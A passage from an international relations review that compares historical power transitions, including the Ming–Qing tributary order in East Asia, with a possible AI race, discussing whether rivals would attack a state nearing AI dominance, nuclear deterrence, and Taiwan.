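Mandle compares Britain's position between 1885 and 1914 with that of the United States since 2000, using the political scientist George Modelski's theory of long cycles. In this theory, a world leader emerges from a global war and sets up an order. It gradually loses legitimacy and then its lead in power, until there is another global war. The table gives shares of the world total. "Military strength" is an average of naval, land, air, and missile and nuclear power, where a state had them.

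| Measure | Britain, 1885 to 1914 | Germany, 1885 to 1914 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CINC | 21.6% to 13.8% | 11.4% to 15.8% | 15.3% to 13.3% (2002–16) | 15.4% to 23.1% (2002–16) |
| Naval tonnage | 29.9% to 31.8% | 5.7% to 13.7% | 44.6% to 40.8% (2010–20) | 4.8% to 9.5% (2000–20) |
| Military strength | 18.4% to 20.0% | 5.7% to 12.6% | 21.3% to 19.6% (2000–22) | 5.5% to 7.6% (2000–22) |

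Britain declined economically and demographically, but its share of naval tonnage rose slightly and its share of military strength did not change significantly. Mandle takes this as support for historians who think others have exaggerated British decline. The United States has lost ground at sea but keeps a much larger lead over China than Britain had over Germany. In 1914 Germany had 43% of Britain's naval tonnage and 63% of its military strength. In the latest figures, China has 23% of American naval tonnage and 39% of American military strength.

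Mandle concludes that China has risen faster than Germany did on every measure. The start and end figures support this for CINC, on which China gained about 0.55 percentage points a year and Germany about 0.15. But by the same figures, Germany gained faster in naval tonnage, at about 0.28 points a year against about 0.24 for China, and in military strength, where the gap was wider. Mandle projects that China will have only about 14% of world tonnage in 2040, against 37% for the United States, although Chinese shipyards may build enough to exceed that share.

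Mandle discusses, but does not measure, what may be the most useful difference between Germany then and China now. Germany bordered a growing Russia and believed that waiting would favour Russia. China has no such neighbour, so it has less reason to hurry as long as its economy keeps growing. Mandle suggests that the pressure to act may instead fall on the United States, as Copeland also thought.

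## The tributary order of East Asia

Most research on shifts in power draws on Europe or on the period since 1816. The most often cited example of a stable hierarchy outside Europe is East Asia between 1368, when the Ming dynasty took power in China, and the Opium War with Britain, which began in 1839. China was usually far stronger than Korea, Vietnam or Japan, and seldom fought them. The political scientist David Kang, who has done most to bring the case into the study of international relations, argues that the region had hegemony while Europe had a balance of power. *International Order in Historical East Asia* (2019) restates this view. If he is right, balance-of-power theorists are wrong to think that a dominant state always alarms its neighbours. His critics doubt that the region was so peaceful, or that the neighbours accepted China's rank as readily as he thinks.

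### How tribute worked

A neighbouring king became a tributary of China by sending envoys with gifts and asking for investiture, in which the Chinese emperor recognised him as his country's lawful ruler. The king received a seal and a calendar, and dated his letters to China by the year of the emperor's reign. He then sent further missions at intervals, and higher-ranking countries could send them more often and trade more when they came.

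Korea ranked highest and sent several missions in most years. Vietnam ranked highest in Southeast Asia. According to *War, Rebellion, and Intervention under Hierarchy* (Kang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018), it sent 74 missions under the Ming dynasty and 42 between 1644 and 1839, roughly one every four years across the two periods. The envoys travelled for months and typically spent another six in Beijing, where they exchanged news, held meetings and did business.

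Tribute had practical benefits for both sides. Chinese recognition strengthened a tributary king against rivals at home, and the emperor's return gifts were often worth more than the tribute. The Ming banned most private trade by sea for long periods, which made tribute missions one of the few legal ways to trade with China. In return, the emperor got public deference and, if all went well, a peaceful border.

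Korea and Vietnam chose their own officials, collected their own taxes and fought their own wars. Vietnamese rulers called themselves kings when they wrote to China and emperors when they addressed their subjects. The small trading kingdom of Ryukyu kept sending tribute to China after the Japanese domain of Satsuma conquered it in 1609, and hid Satsuma's control from Chinese envoys. Japan stayed mostly outside the arrangement. The shogun Ashikaga Yoshimitsu accepted the title of king from the Ming in the early fifteenth century to gain trade access, but later Japanese writers condemned him for it. Japan's tribute missions stopped in the mid-sixteenth century.

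Chen (2020) points out in *The Chinese Tributary System and Traditional International Order in East Asia* that several of these countries also built smaller hierarchies of their own. Vietnam, for example, took tribute from Champa, a kingdom to its south.

### Kang's explanation of the peace

Kang and his co-authors begin with two realist predictions about a country as strong as China. John Mearsheimer would expect it to conquer its weaker neighbours, and Waltz would expect the neighbours to balance against it. They find little sign of either in Vietnam after the 1420s. Vietnam did not invest heavily in fortifications against China or ally with Champa or Siam, and Champa appealed to China for help against Vietnam. The first Ming emperor had left his descendants a list of fifteen countries not to invade, including Korea, Vietnam and Japan.

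Their explanation is that China and Vietnam both accepted the ranking. Once Vietnam had acknowledged China's superiority, China had less to gain from conquest, and Vietnam had less reason to fear it. This would ease the commitment problem, and Kang thinks Confucian ideas about the duties of superiors and inferiors made China's restraint believable. Kang, Shaw and Fu (2016), in *Measuring War in Early Modern East Asia, 1368-1841*, conclude that cultural consensus, as well as unequal power, keeps hierarchies stable.

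Much of this is compatible with power transition theory. One state had a large lead in power, the states below it were mostly satisfied, and they seldom fought it. Balance-of-power theorists find this pattern harder to explain, although they can use Wohlforth's argument that some leads are too large for anyone to balance.

Vietnam was China's tributary throughout the period, so there are no years without the hierarchy for comparison. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore cannot test whether hierarchy caused the peace.

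### Counting the wars

The data come from official chronicles. *Why was there no religious war in premodern East Asia?* (Kang 2014) used a chronology of China's wars by the Chinese Academy of Military Sciences and a similar Korean work, both based on court records. The 2018 study added a Vietnamese history that court scholars compiled in the nineteenth century. The dataset now has about 1,400 entries, according to USC Dornsife's *Early Modern East Asian Dataset*.

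For the Vietnamese entries, the researchers recorded who took part, distinguishing states from steppe peoples, pirates, rebels, rival dynasties and court factions. They also separated wars from border skirmishes. They could not use the usual threshold of 1,000 battle deaths because the Vietnamese history does not give casualties for each incident, so they classed a campaign as a war if it aimed at conquest or involved a major mobilisation.

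| Source | Years | Battles and incidents in wars between states | Border fighting | Pirate raids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1368–1841 | 26 | 244, all with steppe peoples | 61 |
| Korean | 1392–1841 | 175, all in two wars | 35 | 110 |
| Vietnamese | 1365–1789 | 69, mostly during the Ming occupation | 18 | None |

In the Chinese source, 74% of the fighting with outsiders was against steppe peoples and only 8% was against other East Asian states. The Vietnamese court spent far more time on domestic enemies than on foreign ones. Its history lists 189 internal revolts and struggles over who should rule, more than twice the number of external incidents.

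These counts support Kang's broad picture, but they are less exact than they look. Each entry records an incident, and chroniclers wrote most about fighting in their own country. The Korean source has 100 entries for the Japanese invasions of the 1590s alone, nearly four times as many as the Chinese source has for all wars between East Asian states. The Chinese source lists no such wars after 1644, although Chinese troops fought in Vietnam in 1788–89. Counting years of war avoids some of these problems, but the 2018 article gives Vietnam 27 years of interstate war in its text and 39 in a table.

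Geography also makes a low number of wars less surprising. China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan form six pairs, but only two, China with Korea and China with Vietnam, shared a land border. Four European powers close together on a plain would probably have fought more under any system of rank.

The most serious objection concerns which peoples count as states. Victoria Hui argued in a workshop abstract that historical Asia looks peaceful only because scholars treat most of its political entities as something other than states. The Zunghars, a western Mongol confederation, ruled a large empire in Central Asia and fought the Qing, China's last dynasty, from 1690 until the Qing destroyed them in the 1750s. Much as a balance-of-power theorist would expect, both sides competed for the support of other Mongols and of Tibet's Buddhist leaders, and the Qing made a border treaty with Russia in 1689 that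 helped keep it from siding with the Zunghars.

Kang limits his claim to the Confucian states and uses the fighting on the steppe as a contrast. But the steppe peoples differed from Korea and Vietnam in more than culture. Their cavalry could raid northern China, and in 1449 Mongols captured a Ming emperor. Even if they had been Confucian, China would have had reason to fight them more often than it fought Korea or Vietnam.

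### Three wars that broke the peace

China occupied Vietnam from 1407 to 1427 after intervening against a usurper. Hồ Quý Ly had deposed the Trần dynasty in 1400, and a member of the fallen royal family asked the Ming for help. The Ming sent a small party to restore a Trần king, but Vietnamese troops destroyed it just over the border. The emperor then sent 215,000 soldiers and annexed the country. Lê Lợi, a Vietnamese leader, fought the occupation for about ten years and defeated a large Ming army in 1427. He immediately offered to resume tribute, and the Ming recognised him as king in 1431.

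Kang and colleagues call China's occupation of Vietnam an anomaly and stress that the first request came from Vietnam. However, a strong state can usually find an exiled claimant who wants its help, and China could have restored a king without annexing his kingdom. This was not a power transition, because Vietnam was nowhere near overtaking China. It fits the balance-of-power argument better, since a preponderant state used its strength against a weak neighbour less than ten years after the death of the emperor who had forbidden it.

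Japan started the next major war, the Imjin War, in 1592. Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who had united the country by 1590 after more than a century of civil war, invaded Korea as the first step towards conquering China. Japanese troops reached Pyongyang within two months, but the Korean navy cut their supply lines and Ming armies came to Korea's aid. During a truce in 1596, the Ming offered to invest Hideyoshi as king of Japan. He had expected much more, and he resumed the war the following year. It ended only after he died in 1598.

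The Imjin War has some features of a power transition. Japan's usable power had grown suddenly, and its ruler rejected China's place at the top. But China had several times as many people, and Japan was not close to parity by any broad measure. Organski would have called the attack foolish. The Ming decision to fight beside Korea also resembles ordinary alliance politics, because Korea lay between Japan and Beijing. In the Association for Asian Studies' *East Asian International Relations Peaceful and Stable for Centuries*, Kang presents the war as the great exception to the peace among these states. The war's size also supports one part of his argument, because Japan could ship some 160,000 men to Korea and China could send large armies to meet them, so an inability to fight does not explain the long peace.

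The Manchu conquest of China comes closest to Organski's theory, because a dissatisfied subordinate grew stronger, attacked the dominant power and replaced it. The Manchus lived northeast of China, and their leader Nurhaci had himself taken tribute to Beijing. In 1618 he published a list of seven grievances against the Ming and went to war. His successors forced Korea to submit in 1637 and took Beijing in 1644.

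Even so, the Manchus had not overtaken China in population or wealth. There were perhaps a million Manchus and well over 100 million Chinese. Chinese rebels captured Beijing first, the last Ming emperor to rule there hanged himself, and a Ming general let the Manchus through the Great Wall to help him fight the rebels. A power transition theorist can reply that power includes political capacity, which the Ming had lost, much as Iran's revolution gave Iraq its chance in 1980. This defence is reasonable, but it makes China's internal breakdown the main cause, whereas Organski emphasised national growth.

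The war changed who led the order, but the Manchus, who had named their dynasty the Qing in 1636, kept most of the old rules. They governed through the same ministries and examinations and expected the same tribute from Korea and Vietnam.

### How dynasties fell

Ma and Kang, in *Beyond Power Transitions* (2024), extend the argument to about 1,500 years of East Asian history. They find that internal challenges set off almost every regime change before the twentieth century. In 1368, for example, the Mongol rulers of China lost the country to rebels, one of whom founded the Ming dynasty. They also find that even the exceptions differed markedly from what power transition theorists would predict. Kang said in ChinaTalk's *Asia's Great Power Wars* that great powers often stumble for internal reasons and less because of external threats.

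This finding is a useful corrective to the Thucydides Trap but a weaker test of power transition theory. Organski wanted to explain wars over leadership, and a dynasty can fall without such a war. Most of the 1,500 years also predate the industrial period, to which he limited the theory, so the finding counts more against Kim, who applied it to earlier wars.

The internal and external causes of the Ming dynasty's fall are hard to separate. The Ming raised taxes to pay for the war against the Manchus, and those taxes helped drive peasants into the rebellions that brought the dynasty down. Its fall is closer to Gilpin's picture of an overstretched hegemon than to Organski's theory.

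### Power behind the ritual

Several scholars think Kang has mistaken the language of Chinese diplomacy for its substance. In *Cultural Realism* (1995), Iain Johnston studied classical Chinese military texts and Ming officials' advice on the Mongols. He found two strategic cultures. The Confucian one ranked good government and diplomacy above force. The other, which he called parabellum after the Latin advice to prepare for war, treated conflict as constant and favoured attacking when strong enough. Johnston concluded that parabellum guided policy towards the Mongols, while Confucian ideas mostly supplied justifications.

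Yuan-kang Wang reached similar conclusions without giving culture much of a role. In *Harmony and War* (2011), he argued that Chinese rulers attacked when strong and defended or compromised when weak. The early Ming emperors, for example, sent armies deep into Mongolia, while later ones built walls.

Wang's best evidence comes from before the Ming. According to *Explaining the Tribute System* (2016), states formed a hierarchy when their power was unequal and treated each other as diplomatic equals when it was equal. The Song dynasty, which ruled most of China from 960, could not defeat the Liao, a northern empire. In 1005 it agreed to pay the Liao silver and silk every year, and the two emperors addressed each other as brothers. After the Jin dynasty conquered northern China in 1127, the Song emperor had to accept the status of a Jin vassal. China's rank fell with its power even though its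 officials had not given up Confucianism.

Peter Perdue questions whether a tributary system existed. The idea comes largely from the historian John Fairbank, who offered it in 1968 as a preliminary framework. In *The Tenacious Tributary System* (2015), Perdue argues that China's foreign relations were a changing mixture of trade, force, diplomacy and ritual, and that its neighbours interpreted the rituals in their own ways. When Britain sent Lord Macartney to ask for better trading terms in 1793, Chinese officials even recorded him as a tribute envoy. Fairbank himself saw that this made the records of earlier missions hard to interpret.

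This weakens Kang's use of Vietnam's missions as evidence that it accepted Chinese authority. The missions still had meaning, because Vietnamese rulers repeatedly asked for investiture and their own court history confirms much of the practice. Smith (2013) complains in *Mapping China and the Question of a China-Centered Tributary System* that the reaction against Fairbank has led scholars to ignore his valuable research on how tribute worked. Perdue's criticism is strongest against the belief that one set of rules governed all of China's relations, and weaker against the claim that Korea and Vietnam usually followed similar rules.

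Feng Zhang's *Chinese Hegemony* (2015), a study of early Ming relations with Korea, Japan and the Mongols, argues that China's neighbours could identify with its order, defer to it out of self-interest, use it to get access to trade, or leave it. In Zhang's account, Chinese rulers also acted from mixed motives, partly Confucian ideas of proper relationships and partly calculation. Hui's *'Getting Asia right'* (2023) objects that Zhang finds Chinese coercion compatible with both motives, so Confucianism cannot explain why China was coercive at some times and restrained at others.

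Korea's deference to China could be highly calculated. In 1370 King Kongmin became a Ming tributary but also sent troops into territory that the Ming had warned him to leave alone. In 1388 the two countries nearly went to war over land in the north, but the Korean commander turned his army around and seized power at home. After the Ming invaded Vietnam, King T'aejong told his officials to serve China faithfully while strengthening fortifications and storing supplies. Ji-Young Lee, in *China's Hegemony* (2016), adds that Korean and Japanese leaders accepted or defied China partly based on what would help them against domestic rivals.

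A state that prepares to defend itself against another while professing loyalty to it is balancing, though modestly. Kang's claim that China's neighbours did not balance is therefore more accurate for alliances than for defences, and more accurate for Vietnam than for Korea.

### Why the neighbours seldom fought

Three explanations of the peace remain plausible, and they differ about when it should have broken down.

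| Explanation | Why there was little war | When war should have become more common |
|---|---|---|
| Preponderance | Weaker states could not hope to defeat China | When China weakened, whatever its neighbours believed |
| Shared culture | Both sides accepted the ranking and its duties | When a neighbour, or China's own rulers, stood outside Confucian culture |
| Distance and low stakes | Conquest cost more than it was worth | When a neighbour became dangerous or easy to conquer |

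For most of the Ming and Qing periods, China was strong, and Korea and Vietnam were Confucian and expensive to occupy. It is impossible to tell which of these three conditions mattered from periods when all three held, so the useful evidence comes from times when one was missing.

Korea provides two such tests. In the 1620s the Ming were weakening, and Korea had strategic reasons to reach an understanding with the Manchus. King Kwanghae tried to do so, but in 1623 he was overthrown by opponents who thought this disloyal to the Ming. The Manchus invaded in 1627 and again in 1636. Beliefs about proper loyalty affected Korean policy even when following them harmed Korea, although gratitude for Ming help against Japan may have mattered as much as Confucianism.

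After Korea submitted to the Manchu Qing dynasty in 1637, educated Koreans still regarded the Manchus as barbarians and privately went on using the Ming calendar. King Hyojong, who reigned from 1649 to 1659, built up a force of musketeers and hoped to attack the Qing, but never did. For more than two centuries, Korea paid tribute to a dynasty that many of its leaders despised. Unequal power explains this tribute much better than shared belief does. A supporter of Kang could point out that the Qing gradually took on the role of a Confucian dynasty, but Korea submitted well before its leaders accepted them as one.

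Burma provides a rough test of culture's effect. Like Vietnam, it was far from Beijing and much weaker than China, but it was a Buddhist kingdom outside Confucian politics. The Qing invaded Burma four times between 1765 and 1769 but sent an army into Vietnam only once. This partly supports Kang, though Burma was also expanding at the time and threatening small states on China's border, so the stakes were higher.

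The third explanation best accounts for China's own restraint. Hui argues in *East Asia's Uneasy Long Peace in Historical Perspective* that Chinese rulers learned from earlier campaigns that fighting in Korea and Vietnam was futile and brought heavy losses. The Sui dynasty collapsed soon after its invasions of Korea between 598 and 614. The Song attacked Vietnam in 981 and 1077 and failed both times, even though Vietnamese rulers had been receiving investiture since the 970s. China stopped treating Vietnam as a lost province only after the defeat of 1427.

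These cases suggest that unequal power kept the neighbours deferential, while the cost of conquest kept China from demanding more than deference. Shared culture gave both sides an easy way to express this arrangement, and sometimes a reason to keep to it. But the ranking could not easily adjust when power shifted. Hansen (2011), in *International Relations Discovers the Chinese Tribute System*, points out that only war, not tribute, could register such changes. Gilpin saw the same danger in the gap between a state's prestige and its power.

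If culture mattered most to the old peace, China could not recreate it today just by becoming strong. Kang holds that legitimacy rather than size makes a hierarchy stable, and in Wu's *Strong China Has Meant Peace in East Asia, Not Conflict*, he doubts that modern China has that legitimacy. If China's preponderant power mattered most, its neighbours might eventually defer to it again whether or not they admired it, unless an outside power gave them an alternative.

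Court debates are the best evidence. Officials' objections to an invasion would support Kang if they said it would wrong a loyal tributary, and Hui if they concerned disease, supplies and expense. Kang and colleagues found no debates about conquering Vietnam in the centuries after the occupation, but this fits either view, since a government has little reason to discuss conquest if it thinks it hopeless or wrong. The decision to leave Vietnam in the 1420s is more informative, because Ming emperors had come to see the occupation as a distraction, a practical objection of the kind that would support Hui.

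## Would rivals attack a state close to dominance in AI?

Korea and Vietnam lived for centuries beside China, a state they could not hope to match. Some researchers think artificial intelligence could soon give one country an even larger lead over all others. The countries falling behind would include nuclear powers, and they would have a chance to act before the lead was complete.

Such a lead might come from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do nearly all important mental work at least as well as people, or from superintelligence, which would do nearly all of it far better. AI systems that can do AI research could produce better systems, which would do the research faster still. If this happened quickly in one country, that country might gain a decisive strategic advantage.

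If one state came close to dominance in AI, its rivals would face a fast, deep and perhaps permanent decline, which Copeland thought was the usual cause of major wars. The shift might also meet Powell's condition for bargaining to fail, since a state about to become dominant cannot bind itself to share its gains later. Balance-of-power theorists would expect the other powers to resist. Power transition theorists would worry less if the state pulling ahead were already the dominant power. But if progress is that fast, a challenger could also overtake the dominant power within months, with much less warning than industrialisation gives.

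### How fast AI is improving

From August to October 2026, staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, a leading American AI company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

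That figure is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR found an index of test scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

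METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but METR thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Theories of preventive war concern relative power, and faster progress at one company does not by itself change the balance between countries. Suppose a leading country's AI improves by 10 points a year on some scale and its rival is six months behind, a gap of 5 points. If both double their pace and the rival stays six months behind, the gap grows to 10 points. If only the leader doubles its pace, the gap is 15 points after a year, and the rival needs another year and a half to reach the level the leader has at that point.

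METR's data can't show which of these is happening. Its estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR suggested that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic is widening its lead.

### Why a rival might attack

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify an American race to superintelligence also give reasons against it. People who favour a race assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about survival. If these assumptions are right, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence and might attack it. Katzke and Futerman think the two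 states would probably try a limited attack, since an all-out nuclear war would be as bad for them as the dominance they wanted to prevent.

The United States could avoid an attack if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence would do, but then it would have no reason to race them. It could try to work in secret, but the project would need too much electricity, equipment and staff to hide. Its rivals might also not attack because they expected to win the race themselves, but that would require a very close race, leaving nobody time for safety work.

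Racing does not produce a lasting lead if rivals can steal the results, but preventing theft gives rivals more reason to attack. Heavy security also tends to concentrate a project in a few places, which makes the project easier to destroy.

The criticism works against anyone who accepts both assumptions, but either may be false, so it does not show that an attack is likely. Rivals might also steal enough to stay a few months behind, which could leave the United States with a lead that is useful but too small to be worth a war. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict, but its players risked nothing by attacking.

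In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also expect rivals to interfere, but think the threat of interference could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other. Any state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, so it would have less reason to try. This is a form of balancing in which states hold the leader back instead of building up their own strength.

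The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate if attacked, and both sides can usually tell whether an attack has occurred. Under the proposed arrangement, governments would have to decide when ordinary research had become a bid for dominance, and they might disagree. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war and proposes relying on restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

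Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they think a government might risk nuclear war, as Kennedy did over Cuba, if a rival's AI was clearly improving itself rapidly. Kennedy chose a blockade over an air strike, though, so the crisis is better evidence that governments will run risks to stop a shift in power than that they will attack.

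### Whether nuclear weapons would still deter

Fearon doubts that AI would change the balance of power enough to cause a preventive war, though his account of the commitment problem helps explain the fear of one. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he argues that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so even enormous economic growth from AI would not let one nuclear power safely conquer another. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

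To escape this, a state would need either to destroy all its rival's nuclear forces at once or to build a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at the same time, and thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation nobody could test beforehand. The rival could add decoys, protect its communications or find other ways to deliver its weapons.

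A strike meant to destroy a country's whole nuclear arsenal would have to be very reliable. Suppose the country has 100 hidden warheads and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, there is a 63% probability that at least one survives. Even at 99.9%, the probability is nearly 10%, and the attacker could not be sure in advance whether its chance of destroying each warhead was 99% or 99.9%.

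Fearon compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which the side willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war wins. A much stronger army helps less than it would in a contest of strength, especially if the weaker side cares more about the outcome. If he is right, a state that falls behind in AI can still protect its vital interests, so it has less reason to launch a preventive attack. Such an attack would also be very dangerous if the leading state had nuclear weapons.

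The argument is weaker for the period before a threatened state has adapted its forces. Fearon accepts that AI could improve the chances of a first strike against current forces, and that fear of such a strike could make leaders quicker to fire in a crisis. He is also sceptical of arguments that assume AI could do anything the laws of physics allow, because no sensible policy could follow from them. Rendall and colleagues are more cautious about setting limits on what a superintelligence could do. Their caution justifies uncertainty about deterrence in the long run, but it is a weak reason to start a war now.

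### Whether a strike would help

Israel destroyed Iraq's main reactor in one raid in 1981, but a large AI industry has no equivalent target because it depends on chip factories, data centres, power supplies, trained models and researchers. Models are also files that their owners can copy. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotaging an AI project would be relatively easy, while Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough. An attacker might well delay a project, but the delay would only help if the attacker could use the time to catch up.

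A rival may also have better ways to catch up than attacking. In another chapter of the collection, Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the American research institute RAND, suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then copy it and put it to better use. An attack could then do China more harm than good by disrupting the research it wanted to steal. If China expected copying to work, it would see its decline as temporary, and Copeland would expect it to compete hard instead of starting a war.

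Small covert attacks are harder to deter than open ones. The victim may not know who was responsible, and a threat to start a nuclear war over a damaged data centre is not very believable. Threatening to damage the attacker's own AI industry may not work either, because a state that is behind in the race has less to lose from such an exchange. Sabotage and espionage therefore seem much more likely than an open military strike, although either could lead to a wider conflict.

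The table compares AI with the conditions that earlier theories associate with preventive war.

| Condition | Who stressed it | Does it hold for AI? |
|---|---|---|
| A large, fast shift in power | Powell | Perhaps, if AI could overcome nuclear deterrence |
| A shift the rival can see | Debs and Monteiro | Partly; data centres are easier to see than unreleased models |
| A strike with a good chance of success | Levy, Lee | Doubtful; a delay is easier to achieve than a permanent halt |
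| Acceptable losses | Levy | Not if nuclear war follows |
| No other way to catch up | Copeland | No, while rivals can copy, steal or build their own AI |
| An existing dispute | Vasquez | Yes, above all over Taiwan |

### What rivals can see

In Debs and Monteiro's model, the danger is greatest when an attack would be worthwhile but the other side's programme is hard to detect. AI partly fits this description. Outsiders can observe data centres and test the models companies sell, but they know much less about the models companies use internally. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative, because the company thought the evidence could help other developers.

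The redactions may not keep much from China. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that the Chinese government will follow American AI closely and that American projects probably lack the security to prevent it. China could learn the main finding of METR's study without spying, since METR published it and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) appeared the same day.

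Such information may be harder to interpret than to obtain. METR's staff had extensive access to Anthropic's data and still could not say whether progress had sped up by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. A foreign government with stolen data would face the same problem and might assume the worst.

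Inspections could reduce suspicion, as they sometimes do for nuclear programmes. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, which would help inspectors. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that military and civilian AI are so similar and so closely connected that inspectors would need access to a country's military and economic secrets. Their view fits the industry in 2026 better, because the companies doing the most advanced research also sell their models to the public.

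Kreps and Brundage draw opposite conclusions about how fast the AI race should go. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI in which nobody knows how far the others have got, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Brundage thinks competitors in a fast race will neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument resembles Fogg's point that a slow shift in power gives states more time to fight. But Kreps's argument requires openness as well as speed, and governments racing each other have good reasons to keep secrets.

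### What leaders believe

Mueller argues that stability depends more on what leaders think AI can do than on what it can actually do. A government may attack because it believes a rival will soon be able to disarm it, even if Fearon is right that this is practically impossible. It may also do nothing about a real danger because it regards superintelligence as science fiction.

Suppose a government would lose 100 if a rival gained AI dominance and 1,000 in a nuclear war. A strike has a 50% chance of stopping the rival's project and a 2% chance of causing a nuclear war, so the expected loss from war is 20. If the government thinks the project has a 10% chance of leading to dominance, the strike prevents an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5, and the government holds back. If somebody convinces it that the chance is 60%, the strike prevents an expected loss of 30, and it attacks, although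 the project hasn't changed. But if the risk of nuclear war is 6%, the expected loss from war is 60, and even a government certain that dominance was coming would hold back, because the strike would prevent an expected loss of only 50.

This creates a problem for people who want governments to take AI seriously. Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes the choice as a trap, because fully informing policymakers about powerful AI could make preventive war more likely, but keeping them uninformed seems irresponsible. Rendall and colleagues note that complacent leaders are less likely to start a preventive war but may underestimate the danger of losing control of AI. Leaders who ignored the subject for years could also panic if they had to learn about it in a crisis.

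American leaders have said publicly that they expect AI to determine who leads the world. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Katzke and Futerman point out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority", which gives China and Russia a reason to worry. But according to IAPS, influential people in China are more likely than influential Americans to doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence. That doubt makes an attack less likely for now, but it could disappear quickly if Chinese leaders saw convincing evidence to the contrary.

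RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* ("Geopolitical risks in a race towards artificial general intelligence") suggests that uncertainty might strengthen the pressure for preventive action, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they cannot tell how large or close the danger is. American and Israeli attacks on nuclear programmes offer limited guidance, because those governments knew what a working bomb could do, whereas no government has yet seen what a superintelligence could do.

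### An attack by the leading state

The leading state could also attack its rivals. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined the variables that affect the risk of preventive attack and applied them to three scenarios. They concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to start a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent another state from gaining one. They reached the same conclusion in a retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

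Several ideas from earlier theories support this ranking. Once AGI exists, leaders no longer have to guess whether it is possible, and the state that has it knows better than anyone what a rival's AGI could do. That state may also have new means of attack. Levy and Copeland would also look for the preventive motive in a state that is ahead but expects to lose its lead.

American restraint during the nuclear monopoly of 1945–49, the closest historical precedent, suggests that a state with a monopoly on AGI would not attack its rivals. Such a state would also have to consider its rivals' nuclear weapons, which President Truman did not have to do. Burdette and Demelash's finding is therefore about which of two unlikely wars is more likely. It still matters for policy, because rivals that expect the leader to attack them after it gets AGI have more reason to act before then.

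### Taiwan

Taiwan is an obvious case to consider for a theory in which war requires both a shift in power and something to fight over. China claims the island, the United States arms it, and Taiwanese factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips, which AI companies need. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

AI could cause a war over Taiwan without anyone attacking an AI project. If Chinese leaders thought they had a reasonable chance of taking the island today but expected American AI to make an invasion hopeless in five years, they would have a preventive motive to invade now. They would have a reason to wait if they expected China to gain more from AI than the United States would.

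Nuclear weapons are less reassuring for territory that a nuclear-armed state does not consider vital than for the American or Chinese homeland. Fearon thinks AI could help an opponent seize or defend such territory. Better targeting, for example, might help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an invasion. But he expects AI to favour defenders overall, because an attacking force has to expose itself as it crosses open ground or water.

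If American export controls keep the best chips from China, then a war that stopped production in Taiwan's chip factories would hurt China less than the United States. On Copeland's view of trade, the controls might also make war more attractive to China, as the oil embargo did for Japan. But unlike a shortage of oil, a shortage of AI chips would not stop China's ships and aircraft from moving, and China still buys many ordinary chips from Taiwan. It can also invest in its own factories, which is slower than conquest but much less dangerous.

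A war over Taiwan could also spread to AI facilities. Mueller notes that either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or pressure its government, even if AI had no part in causing the war.

### RAND's models of the race

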